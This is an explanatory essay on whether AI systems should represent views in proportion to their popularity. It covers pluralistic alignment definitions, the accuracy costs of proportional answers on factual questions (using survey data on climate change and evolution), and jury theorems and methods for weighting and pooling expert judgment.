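# When AI systems should not represent views in proportion to how many people hold them

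## What does it mean for an AI to represent views in proportion?

Viewpoint proportionality is the rule that an artificial intelligence (AI) system should represent each view on a question in proportion to the share of a population that holds it. The rule comes from pluralistic alignment, AI research on how a system should behave when the people it serves disagree. Most of that work deals with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large bodies of text and write responses to a user's question or instruction (the prompt). Proportionality has democratic appeal and is right for some purposes. It works less well for questions of fact, especially where some people know much more than others, and for positions that advocate harm. How serious these problems are depends on what "in proportion" means, because the phrase has several meanings.

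### The formal definition

The technical form of the rule is distributional pluralism. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a roadmap for pluralistic alignment, call a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population when it is as likely to give any particular response as that population is. In symbols:

$$P_M(y \mid x) \approx P_G(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is one possible answer, $M$ is the model, and $G$ is the reference population, the group whose distribution of views the model has to match. The vertical bar means "given", so $P_M(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers $y$ when it receives the prompt $x$, and $P_G(y \mid x)$ is the share of people in $G$ who answer $y$ to the same question. The formula has to hold for every answer, including the rare ones. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*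 (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 70% of the population holds an opinion and the model generates that opinion 70% of the time.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) uses a Pew Research Center survey question about how much priority the US government should give to more education spending. Of the respondents, 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% "an important, but not a top priority", 8.2% "a lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done". A model that matched these shares would pick the last option about once in 25 runs. Researchers measure how closely a model matches the respondents by calculating a distance between the two distributions of answers. A common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they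 have no answer in common. A model that always gave the most popular answer, "a top priority", would score about 0.46 here.

Sorensen and colleagues define two other kinds of pluralism. Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, regardless of how many people hold each one. (The name comes from the "Overton window", political science's term for the ideas that the public considers acceptable.) The number of people matters only in deciding whether an answer counts as reasonable, because one way to qualify is for a significant part of the population to agree with it. Current models do not do this especially well. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 60 questions with 1,208 participants in the United States. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1.0 would mean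 that every viewpoint was represented.

Steerable pluralism is the ability to answer faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a religious tradition or a school of philosophy. A steerable model can give a good utilitarian answer to a user who wants one, even if few people are utilitarians.

### Frequency, space and credence

Suppose a town plans a bypass and surveys its residents on whether the road will cut traffic in the centre. Sixty percent think it will, 30 percent think it will make no difference, and 10 percent think it will make traffic worse. If people then ask an AI system the same question, its answers could be proportional to this split in at least three ways.

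The formula above describes **frequency**, or how often the system gives each view across many conversations. Out of 1,000 people who ask, about 600 read that the bypass will cut traffic, 300 that it will make no difference and 100 that it will make things worse. Each person sees only one answer, not the split. Two neighbours who ask separately have a 54% chance of getting different answers ($1 - (0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.54$).

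Proportion can also be a matter of **space** within one answer. Everyone then reads the same 500 words, with 300 on the majority view, 150 on the view that nothing will change and 50 on the pessimists' view. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hotel where 60% of reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. A system that searches the reviews and summarises what it finds tends to pick up mostly the satisfied ones, so the user never learns how many guests complained. The paper's method instead selects reviews whose mix of opinions matches the whole collection. On "proportional accuracy", which measures whether the answer conveys how common each view is, a panel of AI models scored this method 8 percentage points above one that simply maximises diversity. The two methods scored about the same on "viewpoint coverage", which measures whether every view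 appears. A summary can therefore pass the Overton test and still mislead readers about how opinion divides.

Proportion can also apply to **credence**, the probability that a person or system assigns to a claim being true. A system proportional in this sense would tell every user that the bypass has a 60% chance of cutting traffic, a 30% chance of changing nothing and a 10% chance of making matters worse. This turns a count of people into a degree of confidence, but the two can differ widely. Every resident in the survey might be completely certain of their answer, and a good traffic study might justify a credence of 95% in the least popular one.

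A system can easily be proportional in one of the three senses and not in another. It can spend half of an answer on a view and then give that view a 2% chance of being right. It can also express the same 60% credence in every conversation, without varying what it tells people.

### Reporting a view and asserting it

An AI that says "Thirty per cent of residents think that the bypass will make no difference" is reporting what residents think, whereas one that answers "The bypass will make no difference" in 30% of conversations is making a claim about traffic. Suppose the road opens and traffic in the centre falls sharply. The report is still accurate, but the claims that the bypass would make no difference were false, and so were those that gave the pessimists' view. About 400 of the 1,000 people who asked therefore got a wrong answer.

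Language models also don't do these two things equally well. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compares two ways of getting opinion distributions from models. In the first, each model wrote out the percentages it expected for a group. The second used the probabilities the model gave each answer option when told to respond as a typical member of that group, which determine what it answers. On questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, the two methods gave different most likely answers 37% of the time, averaged over three models.

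The written percentages were closer to the human data, with alignment scores of 0.84 to 0.88 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the answer probabilities. Most of the gap comes from the models' answers bunching on one or two options. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, averaged 0.77 for the human respondents and 0.17 to 0.51 for the models' answers. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models describe a distribution of human responses more accurately than they simulate it, and *BehaviorBench* (2026) finds the same in most general-purpose models on a wider set of behavioural tasks.

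The scores can be misleading. For one model, Mongolia came second out of 66 countries and regions in alignment, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the data, since Mongolian opinion is spread nearly evenly over the options and the model's written percentages are also fairly even. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer who wants users to know how opinion divides would do better to have the model describe the division than take each side in turn.

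### The case for proportionality

The argument from representation starts with how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two groups of evaluators, one making up just over half of the population and the other just under half. The basic form of the method produces a model that gives the larger group's answer every time. If a handful of people change their minds, the model always gives the other group's answer instead. In either case, the model never expresses the view of nearly half the population.

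Their alternative requires that

$$\frac{\pi(y_k)}{w_k} \geq \alpha$$

for every group $k$, where $w_k$ is the group's share of the population, $\pi(y_k)$ is the probability that the model gives that group's favourite answer, and $\alpha$ is a number above 0 and at most 1 that sets how strict the requirement is. At $\alpha = 1$ the match is exact. Social choice theorists already have a rule that achieves this, under the unflattering name of random dictatorship: draw one person at random and do what that person most wants.

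It has a second attraction, which is that lying does not pay. A group with 30% of the population gets its favourite answer 30% of the time, and no misreporting of its other preferences can raise that figure. (The proportionality here concerns first choices only. Nor can any method that sees only pairwise comparisons reproduce it exactly, because populations with different first choices can yield the same comparisons. Kim and colleagues therefore settle for an approximation.)

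Some evidence suggests that ordinary training narrows the range of views. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after alignment training and found that almost all had moved away from the human distribution. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance from US survey answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53. Those models are old, but the bunching that Liu and colleagues measured in later ones looks like the same problem.

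Proportionality also offers some protection against a developer's own bias. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback shifted models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people and away from those of older and religious adults. *POW* (2025), an audit of the political positions that models will argue for, found that most models default to the liberal left. Most also would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that combine economic conservatism with social liberalism. When the standard is proportionality, outsiders can compare a model's answers with published survey results and show where they differ. This is much harder when the standard is the company's own idea of balance.

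The case for representing views in proportion is strongest when the purpose is to simulate a survey. Jo gives the example of a voter who wants to know how Californians will probably vote on a ballot measure before anyone has polled it. The model is then supposed to make the same mistakes people make, and as often. If it left out the residents who misjudge the bypass, it would simulate the town badly. Jo trained a small model further on survey answers, which reduced its average distance from the human distributions from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it had not seen. However, the side effects were unpredictable. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively, so it may be wiser to build a separate model for simulation than to retrain a general assistant.

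### Whose views count

The proportions also depend on the choice of $G$, which has been taken as given so far. Suppose the villages along the bypass route have as many people as the town, and they split 20/70/10 where the town splits 60/30/10. The whole district then splits 40/50/10. Asked about the same bypass, a model that matches the town mostly answers that it will cut traffic, while one that matches the district most often answers that it will make no difference.

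A model can also match the population overall while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses these figures, giving 20% for the first group and 80% for the second, still gets the overall figure of 50% right. Its total variation distance from the population is zero, but its distance from each group is 0.6.

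A general assistant has no obvious choice of $G$. Sorensen and colleagues raise the question about ChatGPT and leave it open, adding that for many open-ended prompts nobody has data on how often people would give each response. On the survey questions they used, the US and Japanese answers were 0.26 apart on the same scale as the Llama figures, so a model that matched one country perfectly would still match the other fairly poorly. In Thakur and colleagues' work, the "population" is the people who wrote the reviews, which they distinguish from the true population. All this weakens the argument from developer bias, because developers can still influence the answers by choosing whose views to represent.

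### Questions of fact and questions of value

Whether a different population should get a different answer depends on the kind of question. "Will the bypass cut traffic in the centre?" is a factual question, because its answer depends on how the world is, even if nobody knows the answer yet. "Is a quieter centre worth losing the meadow that the road would cross?" is a value question, because residents could agree on every traffic count and still disagree about it. "Should the town build the bypass?" is a mixed question, as most policy questions are, because its answer depends on both facts and values.

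*Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) describes part of this difference in terms of evidence. As a system reads more documents, its answer to a factual query should narrow to a single point, whereas its answer to an opinion query should settle on the distribution of opinion in the population. The paper's examples are the US corporate tax rate and what small business owners think of tax policy. The second query is about what people think, so a report of their opinions answers it completely. It does not follow that a system should side with each group of owners in turn when a user asks whether the policy is good.

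The definition of distributional pluralism makes no such distinctions, since its formula doesn't require $y$ to be true or decent. Sorensen and colleagues do have a category of "correct answers", but it belongs to their account of Overton pluralism. If 30% of a population thought that some minority should lose the vote, a model that matched the population would take that position in three conversations out of ten. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a proportional model repeats common opinions more often even when those opinions are harmful, though they think a "window of reasonableness" might reduce the problem.

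## Why should popularity not decide how often an AI asserts a factual claim?

Distributional pluralism doesn't require answers to be true, so a model that follows it on a factual question will give false answers about as often as people hold false beliefs.

### The accuracy calculation

Take a claim A that is either true or false. A share $s$ of the population believes A and everyone else rejects it, while the available evidence makes A true with probability $c$. A model that samples its answers in proportion asserts A in a fraction $s$ of conversations and denies it in the others. It can be right by asserting A when A is true or by denying A when A is false. Adding the two probabilities gives

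$$P(\text{right}) = cs + (1-c)(1-s)$$

A model that always gives the better-supported answer is right with probability $\max(c, 1-c)$, where $c$ is the probability that the claim is true given the evidence. Suppose that 70% of people believe A and that the evidence makes A 99% likely. This model is then right with probability 0.99. A proportional model, which asserts A 70% of the time and denies it otherwise, is right with probability 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.696. If only 30% of people believe A and the evidence is the same, the proportional model is right with probability 0.304, which is worse than choosing at random.

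When $c$ is above one half, the gap between the two models is $(1-s)(2c-1)$. It grows with the share of people who reject the better-supported answer and with the strength of the evidence. If $s$ stays at 0.7 but $c$ is only 0.6, the gap shrinks from 29 percentage points to 6. The gap is never negative, so sampling can at best match the other model.

Asserting a claim in proportion to its popularity makes an AI less accurate even when public opinion matches the evidence. If 70% of people believe a claim that is 70% likely to be true, a model that asserts it 70% of the time and denies it otherwise is right 58% of the time, while a model that always asserts it is right 70% of the time. Psychologists call the mistake of choosing answers as often as they are likely to be right probability matching. For example, if a wheel comes up red 70% of the time, a gambler who bets on red in seven rounds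 out of ten will win less often than one who bets on red every round.

Sampling answers in proportion to their popularity is less accurate on average, but it has one advantage. If A is false despite the evidence, a model that always asserts A misleads every user who asks, while the proportional model tells 30% of them the truth. Someone who worries about a whole society making the same mistake might accept some loss of accuracy for that. The loss is large here, though, because 30% of users get a false answer in the 99 cases out of 100 where the evidence points the right way. Telling every user that A is very likely but not certain gives some protection against the same danger with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

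### Matching people and matching the world

A forecaster is calibrated when the things they call 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time. A proportional model can look calibrated because it also attaches a number such as 70% to a claim, but that number comes from counting the people who believe the claim, regardless of whether it is true. Suppose 70% of the public believes each of 100 claims. A model that asserts each claim 70% of the time matches the public perfectly whether 95 of the claims are true or only 20.

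Jo points out that pluralistic alignment departs from traditional machine learning, which typically assumes that each task has a single correct answer. That departure makes sense for questions about values, but the question of whether a bypass will cut traffic does have a single correct answer.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, want developers to treat factual accuracy as part of a "floor" that no one's preferences can lower. They would measure accuracy with calibration tests and forecasting scores instead of users' approval. The Brier score, a common forecasting score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower is better. For a claim that is 99% likely to be true, a forecaster who says 99% can expect a score of about 0.01, while one who repeats the public's 70% can expect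 about 0.09.

They also define an honest system as one that doesn't produce outputs its own probabilities indicate are false, which rules out proportional sampling on factual questions. A model that gives A a probability of 99% but denies A in 30% of conversations breaks this rule in each of those conversations, and no single user could tell.

The distinction matters in practice because some researchers want to apply population targets to medical topics. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) lists health guidance among the areas where the useful target is often the spread of opinion over plausible alternatives, and it tests its method partly on health questions. A health agency planning a vaccination campaign could use such a model to find out what the public believes, but a patient who asks whether the vaccine works needs an answer based on the medical evidence.

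### Three questions where the public and the evidence diverge

Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) reports a survey of 3,524 US adults from 16 to 22 March 2026. The National Center for Science Education gives the question in *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*: "Which of these three statements about the Earth's temperature comes closest to your view?" Of the respondents, 48% chose the statement attributing warming mainly to human activity, such as burning fossil fuels, 22% chose natural patterns, 12% said there is no solid evidence of warming, and 17% were not sure.

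A month later, from 17 to 26 April, a survey of 1,068 US adults found that a higher share, 59%, thought warming is mostly human-caused, while 27% attributed it mostly to natural changes. The report on that survey, *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, also cites a review of six studies in which 90% to 100% of climate scientists accepted that humans are causing the warming. A model that asserted each view as often as Pew's respondents held it would tell about a third of its users either that the warming is natural or that there is no solid evidence of it.

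Research Co.'s *Canadians and Americans at Odds on Origin of Humans on Earth* (2026) gives the newest figures on belief in human evolution, from an online poll of 1,012 US adults conducted from 4 to 6 June 2026. Asked which statement came closest to their own point of view on "the origin and development of human beings on earth", 47% said that human beings "definitely" or "probably" evolved from less advanced life forms over millions of years. Another 39% said that God definitely or probably created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years, and 14% were not sure. Most of the creationists chose "definitely" (29% of all respondents), so a model that copied both their answer and their confidence would state a falsehood with certainty. In Canada, only 20% chose either creationist statement. Models that matched opinion in each country would tell Americans about twice as often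 as Canadians that God created humans recently, although both populations share the same ancestors.

Genetically modified food is the third case. In *Consumer Food Insights*, Balagtas, Hubbell and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 1,200 US adults from an opt-in online panel between 16 and 20 February 2026. They found that 33% of retirees and 39% of other adults agreed with the statement "Genetically modified food is safe to eat". Those who didn't agree may include people with no opinion as well as people who think it is unsafe. In an older Pew survey, reported by the news site Augusta Free Press, 37% of US adults called such food safe, compared with 88% of scientists from the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

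The same food survey also shows that some respondents gave their answers little thought. It found that 24% of retirees and 31% of other adults agreed that "Food with deoxyribonucleic acid is unsafe to eat". Deoxyribonucleic acid is DNA, which is in nearly everything people eat. A proportional model would presumably warn users about DNA in food in more than a quarter of conversations.

The share of people who hold a view also varies between polls that word it differently, so a model has no single number to match. Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism* reports that in May 2024, 37% of respondents chose creation within the last 10,000 years, 34% chose a middle option, that humans evolved with God's guidance, and 24% said that humans evolved without it. A Pew survey of 36,908 adults in 2023 and 2024 also had a middle option, but only 17% chose its creationist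 statement, that humans "have existed in their present form since the beginning of time", according to Branch's *Vast majority of Americans accept human evolution, new survey finds*.

Pew Research Center had earlier randomly assigned respondents to one of two question formats. When interviewers first asked whether humans had evolved and only then about God's role, 31% rejected evolution, compared with 18% when a single question included the option that God had guided the process. Wu and Bodhwani advise researchers to allow for sampling error in human survey data, but this 13-point difference is far larger than the 3.1-point margin in the Research Co. poll. If a developer matched such figures, how often the model denied evolution would depend on the format of the questionnaire.

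### Popularity as evidence

Defenders of proportionality can answer that popularity is evidence. If nine out of ten people leaving a station say the trains have stopped, a traveller should believe them. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out a general version of this idea in 1785. It is now the best-known of the jury theorems, which Dietrich and Spiekermann describe in *Jury Theorems* (2021) as the technical core of epistemic arguments for democracy.

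Suppose that an odd number $n$ of people vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability $p$, which is greater than one half. Their votes are also independent, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is then

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Condorcet's theorem states that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, this probability is 0.648, the sum of the chance that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) and the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). With 101 such voters, it is about 0.98. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less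 reliable.

| Number of voters | Majority right if $p = 0.6$ | Majority right if $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The jury theorem gives a reason to listen to the public, but it doesn't support proportional sampling even when all its conditions hold. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that jury theorems assume an objectively correct alternative. The theorem is about how often the majority finds that alternative, so a system that relied on it would give the majority's answer every time.

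The share of votes isn't the right credence either. If voters are independent and equally competent, and there is no other evidence, the odds in favour of the answer with more votes are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of votes on each side. With $p = 0.6$, a vote of 7 to 3 gives odds of about 5 to 1, or a credence of 84%. A vote of 70 to 30 gives odds of about 11 million to 1. The share is 70% in both cases, but the credence is 84% in the first and practically 100% in the second.

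### Crowds that are wrong together

The two conditions, competence and independence, often fail. Average competence can be too low even when some people know the subject very well. If a fifth of a population is right 95% of the time and the rest, who hold a common misconception, are right 35% of the time, average competence is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.47. In a vote of 1,001 people in these proportions, the majority would be right only about 1.5% of the time.

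Independence fails when people make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose every household in the bypass town receives the same leaflet about traffic, which has an 80% chance of being accurate. Each resident has a 75% chance of judging correctly if the leaflet is accurate and a 30% chance if it is misleading. In a large town, the majority is then right almost exactly when the leaflet is, which is 80% of the time, and asking another thousand residents would hardly change that. Each resident is right 66% of the time on average, so Condorcet's formula, which assumes independence, would wrongly predict that the majority is almost always right.

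In an earlier working paper, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that independence and competence are fundamentally in tension, and the leaflet example shows how this can happen. Given the kind of leaflet the town got, the residents' errors are independent, but if the leaflet was misleading, their competence is below one half. Averaging over the leaflets raises competence to 66%, but then the errors are no longer independent.

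Surveys of general knowledge suggest that real errors often have this shared form. Gapminder (2017), a Swedish foundation that campaigns against misconceptions about global development, asked the public in 14 rich countries 12 questions, each with three possible answers. Respondents got 2.2 right on average, while random guessing would get 4. A model that reproduced their answers would therefore be right about 18% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. One question was about how many girls in low-income countries finish primary school, and the options were 20%, 40% and 60%. Just 7% of respondents picked the correct answer, 60% (Gapminder, *In all low-income countries across the world today, how many girls finish*).

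People who didn't know the answers would have guessed and scored near chance. Scores well below chance must have a common cause. In a 2020 test of 18 questions in four Nordic countries, 5% of people got every question wrong. If each question had three options, as in the 2017 test, guessing would produce that result in fewer than one person in a thousand. Gapminder's *Sustainable Development Misconceptions Study 2020* (2020) attributes the pattern to similar media images that give everyone the same overdramatic impression of the world. This is plausible, but the scores alone can't establish it.

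Gapminder looks for misconceptions, so these studies don't measure how competent the public is in general. The Gapminder team left a 13th question, on climate experts' forecasts, out of the 2017 score because people were not especially ignorant about it. On another question, 37% correctly identified the share of the world's population in low-income countries, slightly better than chance. Popular opinion can therefore be a fair guide on one factual question and misleading on another, and the size of the majority doesn't show which is the case.

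Education doesn't reliably correct errors that many people share. Among Democrats in the Pew Research Center survey, 63% of those with a high school diploma or less and 90% of those with a postgraduate degree said that warming is mostly human-caused. Among Republicans, the figure was around 20% at every level of education, and 48% of the most educated blamed natural patterns, compared with 29% of the least educated. This looks more like people following their party than judging the evidence independently.

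A widely used AI system could itself cause many people to share a false belief. Kazeev and Phan cite research showing that repetition can make falsehoods feel truer, and they conclude that a model that repeats a misconception helps entrench it. If that is right, proportional answers would gradually make public opinion worse evidence of what is true, as more people came to hold views only because the model had repeated them.

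### How popularity can inform credence

How much a survey should move a system's credence depends on how likely the result would be if the claim were true, compared with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Bayes' rule puts this as

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{survey})}{P(\text{not } A \mid \text{survey})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(\text{survey} \mid A)}{P(\text{survey} \mid \text{not } A)}$$

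For the traveller at the station, the last fraction is very large, because it is unlikely that nine out of ten people would report stopped trains if the trains were running. Unlike the traveller, they have just been on the platform. For the cause of global warming, the fraction is close to 1 once a system has the scientific literature, because hardly any of Pew's respondents have studied the atmosphere and their answers add almost nothing to the research.

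Residents' opinions are some evidence about the bypass, because people who drive through the centre every day know things about its traffic that a planner might miss. If a system starts with a credence of 50% that the bypass will cut traffic, and the survey result is four times as likely if that is true as if it is false, its credence should rise to 80%. The system should then tell every user who asks that the bypass will probably cut traffic, rather than telling four out of five that it will and the fifth that it won't. It should give the 80% figure to users who want a number.

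Bayes' rule also allows some residents' answers to count more than others. A traffic engineer's opinion could reasonably change the odds much more than a neighbour's.

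## How much more should experts count, and who counts as one?

Suppose a traffic engineer, who is right about such things 90% of the time, says the bypass will cut traffic in the town centre. Five neighbours, each right 60% of the time, all say it won't. A head count favours the neighbours five to one, yet the engineer's answer is slightly more likely to be correct.

### Weights for independent judges

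Assume that "yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone gives an opinion. Judge $i$ picks the right answer with probability $p_i$, whichever answer that is, and the judges' errors are independent. If the true answer is yes, everyone on the yes side was right and everyone on the no side was wrong. The probability of getting exactly these opinions is then the product of $p_i$ over the yes side times the product of $1-p_j$ over the no side. If the true answer is no, the roles are reversed. Dividing one probability by the other gives the odds in favour of yes:

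$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{opinions})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{opinions})} = \frac{\prod_{i \in \text{yes}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}}{\prod_{j \in \text{no}} \frac{p_j}{1-p_j}}$$

Each judge contributes one factor, which is that judge's odds of being right. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, state the best decision rule as a comparison of these two products and then take logarithms, so that the factors add up instead of multiplying. A judge's weight is then

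$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A group has its best chance of being right when it adds up these weights and chooses the heavier side, as Nitzan and Paroush (1982) showed in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* and Shapley and Grofman (1984) showed in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*.

The engineer's weight is ln 9, or 2.20, and each neighbour's is ln 1.5, or 0.41. Five neighbours who disagree with the engineer have a combined weight of 2.03, so the engineer outweighs them. A sixth would bring their total to 2.43 and reverse the result. The credence that the bypass will cut traffic is 54% with five neighbours disagreeing and 44% with six, so an AI system with only this evidence should tell users that the question is close to a toss-up.

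| Probability of being right | Weight | Equivalent number of judges who are right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 5.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 11.3 |

Less competent judges can still help if their votes get less weight. Shapley and Grofman consider a group in which two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote would be right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either of the better judges alone. A weighted vote would be right 92.7% of the time, because the two better judges decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

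Sometimes the best rule is to listen to one person. With three judges who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the third outweighs the other two combined. But if the weakest judge improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule. The third judge's weight stays the same, because it depends only on that judge's competence.

Someone who is right less than half the time has a negative weight. People who share a misconception and are right 35% of the time on a type of question would each get a weight of −0.62, so their agreement on such a question would count as evidence for the opposite answer.

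The formula requires knowing each judge's competence, which we rarely do, and a job title is no substitute for that knowledge. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices' judgments, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases. Seidel (2014), in *From Reasonably Scrutinizing Authorities To Scepticism*, replies that many arguments from expert opinion are strong. The weights can accommodate both positions, because an expert who does no better than a layperson on some type of question gets a layperson's weight on it.

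### Why sampling from experts is also wrong

A developer who accepts all this might replace the public with experts as the reference population. If 97 of 100 experts said a claim was true, the model would assert it in 97% of conversations and deny it in the other 3%.

This is more accurate than matching the public, but it has the same flaw. Suppose the experts are independent and, to be pessimistic, each is right only 60% of the time. The 97 who agree outnumber the dissenters by 94, so the odds in favour of the claim are $1.5^{94}$ to 1, or about 36 million billion to one. The model would still give three users in every hundred an answer that was almost certainly false, and a credence of 97% would also be far too low.

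Real experts have often studied the same textbooks and analysed the same data, which weakens this inference just as the shared leaflet did for the town's residents. Suppose all 100 experts rely on one dataset that has a 95% chance of being sound. Each expert has a 97% chance of reaching the right answer if the dataset is sound, and a 97% chance of reaching the wrong answer if it is misleading. If 97 of them agree, we should have 95% confidence in their answer, which is lower than the share who agree.

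*Why Are Experts Correlated* gives a formula for how many independent experts a correlated group is worth:

$$n = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

where $J$ is the number of experts and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 experts are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and no number of additional experts can bring the figure above 5. The formula concerns errors in numerical estimates, so for yes/no questions it is only a rough guide. Lundberg (2017) notes that large groups can still be almost perfectly accurate if the average correlation falls to zero as they grow, but it need not fall when people share information, culture or ideology.

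The philosopher Alvin Goldman examines an extreme case in Goldman (2001), in *Experts*: a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two people's beliefs in a hypothesis $H$. Together, these beliefs multiply the odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

If $Y$ always copies $X$, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, and the second belief adds nothing. The second belief also adds nothing if $Y$ copies $X$ only 40% of the time, as long as $Y$ is equally likely to do so whether $X is right or wrong. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that the principle Goldman draws from this is not true in general. One possible exception is a follower who is good at choosing whom to follow, because they would be less likely to stay with a guru who was wrong.

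In Goldman's view, scientists can work together and still add evidence. One might run a separate experiment, or check a colleague's reasoning for objections the colleague had missed. The second scientist adds evidence if they would have had some chance of catching the first one's mistake.

Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping people whose opinions are correlated into blocs that are roughly independent of each other, then giving each bloc a weight based on how often its collective answer is right. Fifty engineers who all use the same traffic model would count as one fairly good judge, and a team that measured traffic after similar roads opened would count as another. Several chatbots trained on much the same text shouldn't be counted as independent judges either.

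### Pooling probabilities

Experts often give probabilities instead of plain answers. The simplest way to combine them is linear pooling, which takes a weighted average. If expert $i$ states probability $q_i$ and has weight $v_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, the pooled probability is

$$Q = \sum_i v_i q_i$$

Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds instead, which amounts to

$$\frac{Q}{1-Q} = \prod_i \left(\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}\right)^{v_i}$$

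Suppose the engineer gives the bypass a 95% chance of cutting traffic, an economist gives it 50%, and both get equal weight. The linear pool is 72.5%, while the logarithmic pool is 81%, because confident forecasts have more influence on it. This can be dangerous, since a single expert who gives something zero probability forces the logarithmic pool to zero, however many others disagree. But logarithmic pooling handles new evidence better. If every expert learns the same new fact and updates by Bayes' rule, it gives the same result whether the pooling comes before or after the update, which linear pooling generally doesn't.

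Both methods are averages, so two experts who each say 80% produce a pool of 80%. That is sensible if they have read the same study. But if each started at 50% and reached 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, from separate evidence, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a credence of about 94%. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* shows that the competence weights for votes have a counterpart for other kinds of opinion, including degrees of belief, as long as people's contributions are independent.

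Goldman makes a related criticism of a model by the philosophers Lehrer and Wagner, in which people give more weight to those they respect more. The model gives positive weight to anyone who does better than a random device. The guru's followers would therefore repeatedly pull the average towards the guru, although they add no new evidence.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that weights experts by how well they perform rather than how respected they are. Experts answer "seed" questions whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, below the middle one 50% of the time and below the high one 95% of the time. Over 20 seed questions, about two true values should fall outside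 an expert's low-to-high range, so an expert who misses on eight is overconfident.

Cooke's method scores experts on this kind of calibration and on how narrow their ranges are, since a very wide range will almost always contain the true answer. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The organisers then combine the experts' answers to the real question by linear pooling. For the bypass, the seed questions could come from older road schemes whose effects on traffic are on record. The method depends on finding seed questions that resemble the real one, which is much harder for an unprecedented event.

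### Answers that are surprisingly popular

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that can find hidden expertise without knowing respondents' track records. Respondents answer a question and also predict how other people will answer it. The method selects the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most respondents said yes, presumably because it is a large, famous city in the state. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. The "yes" voters expected almost everyone to agree with them, while the "no" voters expected to be in the minority. As a result, "yes" got fewer votes than predicted, so the method correctly selected "no".

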